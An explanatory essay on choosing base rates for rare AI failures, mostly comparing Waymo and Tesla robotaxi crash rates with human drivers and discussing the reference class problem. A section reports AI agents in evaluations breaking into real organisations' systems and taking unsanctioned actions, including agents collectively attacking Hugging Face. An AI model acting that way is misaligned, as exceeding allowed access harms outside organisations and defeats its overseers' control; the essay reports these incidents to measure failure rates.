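# Choosing a base rate for rare AI failures when reference classes disagree

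## What a reference class is and why base rates conflict

The reference class problem is the difficulty of choosing which group of past cases to use when estimating the probability of something in a new case. Insurers face it when they price life insurance, and doctors face it when they tell patients their risk. It matters for AI safety because a developer, insurer or regulator often has to give a single probability that a system will fail in some rare way, such as a driverless car colliding or a language model giving a dangerous answer. The system belongs to many groups of past cases, each with its own failure rate, and one rate can be several times another.

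### Waymo's crashes in four cities

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, released a comparison of human drivers with the driverless taxis of Waymo, the company that began as Google's self-driving car project. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people driving in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, or 0.32 times the human one, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. (A 95% interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in at least about 95% of repetitions.)

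The researchers had to review crash records by hand to reach the count of 64, because federal rules during the study period required companies to report almost any physical contact involving an automated car. People report only larger crashes to the police, and often not even those. The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates to leave 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or were not really crashes, and two more whose narratives were too incomplete to judge. They read the narratives of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and the company's fame. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, and 64 of the 89 occurred in driverless operation.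 Cruise, a rival company, had 50, but only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so a rate can be calculated only for Waymo.

For human drivers, the team took police-reported crashes from state databases and mileage from federal statistics, leaving out interstates and freeways because driverless Waymo cars did not use them. Reading narratives is subjective, as Teoh and colleagues admit, but they had one check on it. The federal records noted some police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had coded "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the "noes". Counting every "maybe" as a crash also raises Waymo's rate.

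The results vary a good deal between cities, which the total does not show. The last column is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, calculated from the study's counts and miles.

| City (years) | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (2021–24) | 31 | 28.202 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 |
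| San Francisco (2022–24) | 25 | 16.030 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles (2023–24) | 6 | 5.170 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 |
| Austin (2024) | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 |
| All four | 64 | 49.957 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 |

Phoenix's human crash rate may be high partly because Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 of damage, against $1,000 in California and Texas. Austin is the exception, with Waymo's rate 3% above the human rate in the preprint and 4% above it in the IIHS news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Rounding probably explains the gap, since the rounded rates give a ratio of 1.034 and the raw counts give 1.036. The difference hardly matters because the sample includes only two Waymo crashes in Austin. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with three, 55% above it.

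### Which rate applies to the next mile in Austin

Suppose a city official wants to know how likely a Waymo car is to crash in the next mile it drives in Austin. She needs a *reference class*, a group of past cases whose failure rate she can apply to a new case. The *base rate* is the number of failures in that class per unit of *exposure*, the amount of activity in which the failure could have occurred. Exposure is measured in miles for a car and in runs or messages for a language model. A *rate ratio* divides the system's failure rate by a comparison rate, so 0.32 means a failure rate 68% lower. When the comparison rate comes from people doing the same task, as in the table, it is called a *human benchmark*.

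*Direct inference* is the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member of it. Waymo cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles, so the probability of a crash in the next Waymo mile is about 1 in 780,000. But if that mile will be driven in Austin, where Waymo cars crashed 3.60 times per million miles, the same reasoning, again from true premises, gives a probability of about 1 in 280,000.

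There are other candidates. Someone who thinks the software has improved could use only Waymo's miles from 2024, which gives 1.18 crashes per million miles. Someone who thinks unfamiliar streets are the main danger could pool Waymo's first calendar year of driverless miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, which gives two crashes in 0.765 million miles, or 2.61 per million. Someone who thinks Austin's roads and other drivers cause most of the trouble could start from the rate for ordinary traffic there, 3.48 per million. All of these beliefs about driving are defensible, but the official wants a single number for one mile.

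### The problem as Venn and Reichenbach put it

The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the problem with a man he called John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty survive another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three proportions can be true together, yet each gives a different expectation of whether Smith will survive the year. Venn pointed out that ordinary logic never produces this kind of conflict. If no man with such a cancer lives five years, then Smith will not, and no other true generalisation can count against that conclusion.

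Venn distinguished a mild and an aggravated form of the problem. In the mild form, one class contains another, as all of Waymo's miles include its Austin miles. The *narrow class* shares more features with the case being judged but usually has less data than the *broad class* that contains it. Venn preferred the narrow class in principle, but he thought statistics were of little use without many cases. He would therefore widen the class by dropping attributes until the extra cases no longer made up for the lost similarity.

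The problem is harder when the classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it, and John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, is deciding whether to go. The advice to prefer the narrower class doesn't help him. The figures are compatible with nearly all consumptive Englishmen dying there, and equally compatible with nearly all of them recovering. Venn allowed that a sensible person would guess that having tuberculosis matters more than being English, but he noted that this guess uses knowledge from outside the statistics.

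Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, named the problem. He wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of an individual future event, we must first put it into a class, and that it will fit into many, "from which different probabilities will result". He recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives a precise definition of Venn's aggravated form. It considers a case *e*, a yes-or-no outcome *F*, and several reference classes. With enough data, one can estimate Pr[*F*(*e*) = 1 | *e* ∈ *S*], which is how often *F* occurs within a class *S*, but one cannot observe Pr[*F*(*e*) = 1 | *e*], the probability for that case alone. The problem arises when *e* belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and *F* has a different probability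 in each.

They illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only 10 paid for. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian and a former scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he is judged as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. The class that combines everything known about him would be Canadian scouts, and he is the only one. Roth and Tolbert conclude more generally that no two people are identical in every way, so anyone who wants data about a person has to include people who differ from him, and can do so in many ways.

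The Austin question also has this crossed form. "Miles driven by Waymo" has a rate of 1.28, and "surface-street miles in Austin", nearly all of them driven by people, has a rate of 3.48. The next mile belongs to both classes, and neither class contains the other. Here, at least, the overlap contains two crashes.

### Hájek's two questions

On Reichenbach's view, a probability is a frequency, so it changes with the class. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued against the hope that a better theory would give the next mile a probability of its own. He began by separating two questions. The metaphysical question is whether a single event has one true probability, independent of any class. The epistemological question is how anyone could know which to use when different classes give different numbers.

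Hájek thought the metaphysical question had an answer. In his view, probability is fundamentally conditional, always the probability of one thing *given* another. The chance of a crash given a Waymo mile and the chance of a crash given a Waymo mile in Austin are different quantities, so they can have different values without conflicting. But he conceded that this doesn't resolve the epistemological question. The official in Austin still has to act on one of these probabilities, and she can't choose between them just by knowing that they are consistent.

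He then went through the main rivals to the frequency theory and found a version of the problem in each.

- On the classical theory, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, and someone has to decide how to divide up the cases.
- On the logical theory it measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion, so it varies with the evidence chosen and with the language used to describe it.
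- On the propensity theory it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Is the set-up here the car, or the car in Austin, or the car in Austin on a wet night?
- Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If they ask only that beliefs be consistent with one another, they escape, since almost any number for the next mile will then do. If they also ask that beliefs follow observed frequencies, they have to say in which class.

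Hájek called the accounts of probability that escape the reference class problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide a decision. I think this is the strongest part of his case, because a safety figure exists only to guide decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in reply to a proposal that probabilities for individuals should count as degrees of belief instead of propensities. It argues that calling them degrees of belief solves nothing until someone works out which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

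### A denial from 2026

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) disputes that there is a problem, arguing that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation to a few features and then turns them into a number. Looking up a frequency in a reference class is one such method, and running a weather simulation is another. Neither method discovers a probability already in the event. Höltgen adds that even Hájek's conditional probabilities leave a choice open, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same description of the same man.

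On this view, a good method is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For a finite set of events, Höltgen defines this as the predicted probabilities summing to the number of events that occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets. The reference class problem then "is not actually a problem", because one chooses the method expected to be calibrated on the set one cares about.

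In the Waymo table, for example, applying the overall rate of 1.28 to each city's miles predicts about 36 crashes in Phoenix (31 happened), 21 in San Francisco (25), 7 in Los Angeles (6) and 0.7 in Austin (2). The predictions must add up to the actual total of 64. That total may be all that matters to an insurer covering the whole fleet, since the errors in single cities cancel out. But an official responsible for Austin needs a rate that works there, and the overall rate predicted less than half of Austin's crashes. Venn had noticed long before that an insurer could rely on totals in this way. His insurance office could charge John Smith either as an Englishman or as a consumptive and still balance its accounts in the long run, so long as customers kept arriving in the same proportions and did not pick whichever label was cheaper. Even so, he thought the rational plan was to collect separate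 figures for consumptive Englishmen.

Höltgen seems right that the purpose of a figure should settle part of the choice, and that we can drop much of the puzzlement about true single-case probabilities. A second paper from September 2026, *A unified interpretation of probability*, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. It claims to dissolve the question of single-case probabilities because physicists can assign a probability to one quantum system only if they can measure the relevant property on an ensemble of such systems. That bears on Hájek's metaphysical question, but a mile in Austin belongs to several ensembles, and the argument gives no way to choose among them.

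The weak point in Höltgen's answer is the word "promises", because we need a record to judge how well calibrated a method is likely to be, and deciding that one cares about Austin does not produce any more Austin crashes. He supports trusting past calibration with a bound on misleading samples. Among samples of *d* predictions, the share whose average error exceeds the population's by ε or more is at most exp(−½*d*ε²). With 500 predictions and an ε of 0.15, that is about 0.4%. For crashes per mile, however, ε has to be around one in a million to be useful, and with 50 million miles the bound is then more than 99.99%, which rules out practically nothing. (Other inequalities use the low variance of rare events and do much better, so the problem is this bound, not the idea of learning from a record.) Höltgen grants that someone who makes only a few decisions with grave stakes cannot hope for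 calibration on so small a set, and he suggests more aversion to risk in such cases. Rare AI failures are often cases of this kind, and for them Hájek's second question remains open.

### Why rarity sharpens the conflict

When an event is common, a reference class can often be narrow and still contain many cases, so we don't have to choose between relevance and quantity until the class is very specific. The human drivers in the IIHS study had 901,525 crashes. Of these, 32,843 were in Austin, and 13,559 of the Austin crashes involved an injury or a death.

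Narrowing a reference class removes failures along with exposure, so Waymo's count soon runs out. Suppose that each new feature, such as day or night, halves both the miles and the crashes. Six features reduce 64 crashes to one, while eighteen would still leave three in the human count. A safer system makes this problem worse because its lower failure rate leaves fewer failures to divide.

Small counts also create disagreements. Waymo's rate in Phoenix went from 3.05 per million miles in 2021 to zero in 2022, then 1.53 in 2023 and 0.96 in 2024, while the human rate there stayed between 4.21 and 5.55. The changes in Waymo's rate are weak evidence about its software, because the 2021 figure rests on one crash in 0.328 million miles and the zero on only 0.454 million miles. Some of the conflict between classes reflects real differences in risk and some of it is luck, and with so few failures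 the two are hard to tell apart. Austin's rate of 3.60 may mean that the city is harder for the cars, or that the fleet was new to it. It may equally be chance, since it reflects two crashes in half a million miles, where the overall rate predicts 0.7.

Narrow reference classes are more likely to contain no events when the failure is more serious. Waymo had 14 crashes with injuries across the four cities: seven in Phoenix, five in San Francisco, two in Los Angeles and none in Austin. The narrowest class therefore gives a base rate of zero for injuries in Austin, where human drivers had 1.44 injury or fatal crashes per million miles. That zero is not a credible estimate of the probability that a Waymo car will injure someone there.

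## Matching the failure, the exposure and the population

Some base rates disagree only because they count different things. Waymo's safety page reports 0.67 crashes per million miles for its driverless cars, counting crashes that injured someone. The IIHS figure is 1.28, counting crashes that a person would have reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates 4.8 to 6.3, counting crashes in four cities that Waymo reported to the federal government. All three can be right, so it would be a mistake for an official to treat them as rival estimates of one risk.

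*RAVE checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation; Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives fifteen recommendations for studies that compare automated cars with human drivers. Six of its fifteen authors worked for Waymo or Cruise, and the rest came mostly from the IIHS, insurers and universities. Much of its advice on matching two data sets addresses five questions: what counts as a failure, what counts as a single failure, what unit measures exposure, who does the reporting, and which population supplies the comparison. Where researchers cannot remove a bias, the checklist recommends testing how much it matters or erring towards underestimating the automated system's safety.

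### What counts as a failure

On its Safety Impact hub web page, Waymo publishes its crash record for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports a rate 82% lower than human drivers' for crashes with any reported injury and 95% lower for crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its rate is also 82% lower for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle and 95% lower for crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself.

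The hub focuses on these outcomes partly because small crashes are hard to match. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported to federal regulators, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and people rarely report collisions that minor. Scanlon and colleagues suggest either keeping only crashes with an objective sign of severity, such as a deployed airbag, or reading crash narratives, as the IIHS team did.

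Tow records are objective, but they can mislead as a measure of damage in crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 federal reports in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Jang argues that damage can't explain the gap, because the automated car is more often the stationary one that gets hit. Fleet operators send a tow truck for any car that can't go back to driving itself, however light the damage. Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way make up 2.2 times as large a share of automated crashes as of human ones if any tow counts as severe, but 0.34 times as large a share if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

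Crashes can also be filtered by blame. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) based its headline on a federal file with two Tesla reports, both about a human driver hitting a stationary Tesla. Leaving such crashes out is reasonable if the human benchmark also leaves them out, but police-reported totals include them. Omitting them only for automated cars would make those cars look a good deal safer by comparison. In Jang's data on the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while the two numbers were equal for human drivers.

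### What counts as one failure

In 2022, American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10,528,849 vehicles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's hub explains the difference with an example. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles.

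A fleet's record is like the driver's, because the company counts its own cars and its own miles, so it should be compared with the figure of 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 makes the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it is, and Scanlon and colleagues note that some published work has made this mistake.

Duplicate reports inflate counts in a similar way. Companies file updated versions of a report, and two companies may file on the same crash, as Cruise and General Motors did many times. Jang started with 3,773 federal filings on automated vehicles and had 2,450 incidents left after a clean-up much like the IIHS team's.

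### The unit of exposure

The exposure has to cover exactly the activity that produced the failures. In June 2026 Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that Tesla had filed 18 crash reports since launching its robotaxis and Waymo about 697. These counts have to be divided by exposure to give crash rates, and Waymo was running around 3,000 cars and more than 500,000 paid trips a week. Some of Tesla's supporters nevertheless took the raw counts as a win for safety.

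Whether an incident is counted as "driverless" can depend on how the company filled in the federal form. For a car with nobody on board, Waymo lists the operator as "None", while Cruise listed it as "Remote". Keeping only the "None" reports from 2021 to 2024 gives 456 incidents, and Jang found that 455 of them were Waymo's. Including the "Remote" reports raises the total to 576. Filtering on "None" therefore selects almost only Waymo's incidents, and the mileage used to calculate the rate has to cover the same set of vehicles as the incident count.

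Sometimes the exposure is itself an estimate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* interpolated Waymo's mileage from public milestones as about 116 million miles, with a plausible range of 100 to 130 million. Because the number of crashes is fixed, the uncertainty in mileage accounts for the whole range of 4.8 to 6.3 crashes per million miles.

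Scanlon and colleagues recommend reporting failures per unit of exposure rather than miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can reflect very different reductions in the crash rate. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash removes a quarter of the crashes when the starting point is 750,000 miles, but half when it is 250,000.

### Who reports

Waymo's hub cites a federal study for the estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of crashes with an injury, are never reported to the police. Elsewhere the same page cites the same study but gives 69.7% for property damage. The discrepancy matters because correcting for unreported property-damage crashes means multiplying the reported count by 2.5 using the first figure, or by 3.3 using the second.

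Waymo applies the 32% correction to its human benchmark for injury crashes and makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. The broad finding holds, but the eight-point difference depends on a national estimate that may not fit every city, and Waymo concedes that an interval for it can't easily be computed. In such cases, the checklist advises reporting results both with and without the correction.

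Companies' reports have a different gap, because their narratives often omit police involvement. Jang had a language model read the narratives that operators wrote and judge whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. A separate field on the form named a police agency in 512 cases. The model judged 240 of these not serious enough to report, and 237 of those 240 narratives didn't mention the police. The model also tended to follow the operator's account of who hit whom. The points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them.

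The IIHS reviewers read narratives from the same federal files, so the same omissions may have lowered their count of Waymo crashes. Jang's model applied a similar standard to a similar set of reports and classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, about a quarter more than the IIHS's 21.6%. This difference does not overturn a rate ratio of 0.32, but it is larger than one would like for a classification step that looks routine.

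### Which population supplies the comparison

Human drivers form more than one population. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, up to June 2026. The last column is the rate ratio.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.10 |
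| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.16 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.13 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |

The human benchmark in San Francisco is 3.4 times the one in Phoenix. Waymo found that drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. A national average would be badly wrong for at least one of those two cities.

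Risk also varies within a city, and a taxi fleet does not spread its miles as residents do. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, correct for this by reweighting. They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and compute the human crash rate λₛ in each cell *s*. Then they average those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to Waymo's mileage there, *m*ₛ:

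reweighted human rate = Σₛ *m*ₛλₛ ÷ Σₛ *m*ₛ

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 3.2. If a driverless taxi fleet splits its miles evenly between the two areas, its crash rate should be compared with 5 per million miles, the rate human drivers would have with the same split.

Using data from 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024, the method raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a multiplier of 1.38. For injury crashes, the multipliers were 1.38 in San Francisco, 1.19 in Phoenix and 1.34 in Los Angeles. The analysis excluded Austin because Waymo had driven too little there.

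All five authors worked for Waymo, and a higher human rate makes Waymo look better, so readers may be suspicious. But the method can also lower the human rate. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a quieter district, and the multiplier was then below 1. In the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, where Waymo's earlier fleet operated, it was 1.01. The reweighting also has only a modest effect on the conclusion. Dividing San Francisco's current human benchmark of 6.71 by 1.38 to undo the reweighting gives about 4.9. Waymo's injury rate is 86% below that, compared with 90% below the reweighted benchmark.

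Time of day matters in the same way. Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when people drive 24.1% of theirs and crash more often per mile. Adjusting for the hour alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 5% for injury crashes. Chen and colleagues had to use human traffic data from 2016 for this, and they couldn't adjust for place and hour together. Waymo (2026) has since announced studies that use more detailed traffic data on when and where people drive.

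The comparison also depends on the kind of driver. The human benchmark on Waymo's hub includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In other research, the company compares its software with NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. No crash rate exists for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. An official who wants to know whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo cars would reduce injuries should use the average driver. If she thinks a licensed machine ought to match a careful person, the average driver is too easy a test, and she can't work out how much too easy from an 82% reduction.

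Professional drivers would be another sensible comparison for a taxi service, but the data are poor. Cruise once compared itself with human ride-hail drivers who, by its figures, crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million miles. That is eight times the reweighted police-reported rate for San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticised the assumptions behind the figure for making ride-hail driving look more dangerous than it is.

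### The early claim about Tesla's robotaxis

A claim about Tesla that circulated in early 2026 gets several of these points wrong. Electrek listed nine crashes that Tesla had reported from its Austin robotaxi service between July and November 2025, and took a total of about 500,000 miles from a chart in a Tesla earnings report. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compared this rate with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. On those figures, Tesla's cars crashed 9 or 3.6 times as often as human drivers.

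The nine crashes are counted under the federal definition, which covers any property damage. They include a collision with an animal at 27 mph, a bump while reversing at 6 mph and a collision with a fixed object in a parking lot. One caused a minor injury. The human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles is 2 per million miles, which is close to the national rate of 1.9 *crashes* and well below the rate of 3.3 crashed *vehicles*, so the comparison also seems to contain the unit error.

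The table below corrects these problems in turn. The "unreported" rows assume that 60% of human crashes go unreported, as the figure of one per 200,000 implies. The last row excludes the parking-lot crash and assumes that 21.6% of the other eight would have been reported to the police, the share the IIHS found among other reports by operators of automated cars.

| Comparison | Tesla crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Tesla rate ÷ human rate |
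|---|---|---|---|
| As published, police-reported | 18 | 2.0 | 9 |
| As published, with unreported crashes | 18 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Crashed vehicles, with unreported crashes | 18 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Police-reportable only, Austin surface streets | 3.5 | 3.48 | 1.0 |

The table shows that choices about counting could account for the entire ninefold gap. The final figure of 1.0 is not evidence that Tesla matched human drivers, because it rests on fewer than two estimated crashes and on a share taken from other companies, used because Tesla had redacted most of its own narratives at the time.

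One mismatch favoured Tesla. Each car carried a safety monitor who could intervene, so the record reflects the software and the monitor together, and the software alone might have done worse.

The exposure figure was also uncertain. Tesla had recorded 14 crashes by February 2026, and Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles based on roughly 800,000 *paid* miles. If that total excludes trips without a customer, it is too small, because the federal data still include crashes on the way to a pickup. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) used the same 14 crashes to estimate Tesla's crash rate at 4 times the human rate using the company's own benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers, and at up to 8 times using federal figures.

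The latest count is 43 crash reports, up from 22 in July. It appears in AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI, and in UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which cites Electrek. Half of the cars were moving at 1 mph or less before the crash, and none was faster than 29 mph. Tesla claimed in October that its cars had injured nobody in 3.11 million driverless miles since January.

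Dividing the 43 crash reports by the 3.11 million miles, which gives 14 crashes per million miles, mismatches both periods and cars. The reports go back to July 2025 and include cars with monitors, while the mileage excludes both 2025 and monitored cars. The same choice of period and cars excludes the minor injury of July 2025 from Tesla's count of zero. The mileage also needs explaining, because in July 2026 Tesla claimed only about 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton (2026), *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Either the service grew eightfold in three months or the two totals count different miles.

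### Counting the failures of AI agents

An even larger apparent conflict arose in 2026 between failure rates for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs of the company's Claude models. In these incidents, which involved six runs, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Six in 141,006 is about 0.004% and ten in 122 is about 8%, so the rates differ by a factor of roughly 1,900.

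Most of that factor probably comes from the exposure. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". In most of its cybersecurity tests the environment has no connection and the prompt tells the model so. The incidents happened because a mistake had left a connection open. The British runs all had internet access switched on. Anthropic's rate is thus a product of two probabilities:

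P(breach) = P(open connection) × P(breach | open connection)

Anthropic's post does not give the number of runs with an open connection. If there were only 73, six breaches would be a rate of 8%, the same as the British rate. If there were 10,000, the rate would be 0.06%, and the large difference from the British rate would still need explaining.

The failures also differ. An unsanctioned action need not involve getting into anyone's systems, so the British definition is probably easier to meet. Reporting matters too, because Anthropic found the breaches by searching its own transcripts, and the two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed them. But both sets of runs were done without the classifiers that normally block misuse.

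Each rate suits a different decision. A manager planning another 100,000 Anthropic tests, with the same mix of set-ups and chance of a mistake, should expect about four runs to end up in a real organisation's systems. A manager deciding whether to give an unfiltered agent an internet connection needs a rate of about 8%. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, whose models run with the classifiers on.

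How one defines a single failure also matters more for agents than for cars. Four of Anthropic's six runs broke into the same organisation during the same test, and code from one of the other two executed on 15 outside systems. The same events can be counted as three incidents, six runs or more than 15 affected systems.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is an extreme example of this. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, a failure rate of 58% per agent. Adding those agents to Anthropic's runs would raise the failure rate from 0.004% to 0.5%, more than a hundredfold, but would raise the number of incidents only from three to four.

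The Hugging Face attack counts as one failure in an estimate of how often tests get out of hand. The agents were exchanging messages throughout, so the 700 that joined in are not 700 separate failures. (The next section covers how to put an interval around failures that come in clusters.) The 58% measures only how many agents join once an attack is under way, and it comes from a single attack. Someone estimating damage might need to know both how often attacks start and how large they grow.

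### Conflicts that survive matching

Human crash rates from two sources can differ widely even after careful matching. For human drivers in San Francisco, excluding freeways, the IIHS reports 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles, while Chen and colleagues report 5.86 before any reweighting. Waymo's rate in the IIHS data, 1.56, is 35% below the IIHS figure and 73% below Chen's. The years differ somewhat, and the boundaries and mileage estimates may differ too, yet the two sources nearly agree for Phoenix, at 4.63 and 4.31. San Francisco is Waymo's worst large city in the IIHS data but its best on Waymo's hub. The hub counts injuries, which explains some of the reversal, but the human benchmark for San Francisco is still less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

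Other conflicts come from real differences between the systems. A car with a human driver always has somebody inside, whereas about half of the driverless cars that crash are empty. Among the more severe crashes that Jang studied, 66% of the human ones and 28% of the automated ones involved an injury. Counting only automated cars with a passenger raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. A passenger deciding whether to get in would want the comparison to exclude empty cars, but a comparison for the city as a whole should include them, because an empty car has no occupant to injure. Excluding them can also introduce another mismatch, since trips with passengers may differ in route and time of day.

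The mix of crash types also differs between automated and human driving. Jang tried five definitions of a reportable crash, two of "driverless" and a reweighted human sample. In every case, single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of automated crashes than of human ones, between 0.16 and 0.56 times as large. Jang found the same for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, but that result depends more on the language model's coding. On Waymo's hub, the rate ratio for injury crashes is 0.04 at intersections and 0.52 for rear-end crashes. The overall ratio of 0.18 averages over a particular mix of crashes and would change in a city with a different mix.

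Anthropic's three agent incidents raise a similar problem. They involved three models, and only the newest stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. Someone estimating the risk from that model's successor could use all 141,006 runs or only the newest model's runs, which contain one incident. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Suppose Waymo had never driven in San Francisco and we had to predict its injury rate there from its Los Angeles data. Carrying over the raw rate gives 0.86 per million miles. Multiplying San Francisco's human benchmark by 0.35, Waymo's rate ratio in Los Angeles, gives 2.3. The predictions differ by a factor of 2.7, even though both use the same failure, exposure and method of reporting. The actual rate was 0.67. Across the five cities, Waymo's raw rate varies by a factor of 1.7 and its rate ratio by 3.5.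 This favours the raw rate, but five cities is a small sample, and any errors in the human benchmarks also affect the ratios.

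## Estimating a rate from few or no failures

Even when the classes count the same thing, some of their rates are more reliable than others. Austin's rate of 3.60 crashes per million miles is based on two crashes, while the overall rate of 1.28 is based on 64. An interval shows how uncertain each rate is. Calculating one for every candidate class before comparing them is useful because the difference between two rates may be no larger than chance would produce.

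### Exact intervals for small counts

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate λ and its failures occur independently of one another. Over *m* miles it will then have μ = λ*m* failures on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k*:

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* ÷ *k*!

The exact 95% interval runs from the smallest to the largest μ that fits the observed count reasonably well. At the upper end, a count of *k* or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. At the lower end, a count of *k* or more would have a probability of 2.5%. For the two Austin crashes, the ends solve these equations:

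- upper end: e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, so μ = 7.22
- lower end: 1 − e^(−μ) (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.24

Two crashes are therefore compatible with anything from 0.24 to 7.2 expected crashes. Dividing by 0.555 million miles gives 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles. Dividing that by the human rate of 3.48 gives a rate ratio of 0.13 to 3.7, so Waymo's cars in Austin could have been crashing anywhere from an eighth as often as people to nearly four times as often.

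The same method applied to all 64 crashes gives an interval of 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles, which lies inside the Austin interval. If Waymo's rate in the other three cities had also held in Austin, the expected number of crashes there would have been 0.70, and the probability of two or more would have been about 15%. The gap between Austin's rate of 3.60 and the overall rate of 1.28 could easily be luck. But the Austin data would also fit a rate ten times the overall one, so they don't show that the two rates are equal.

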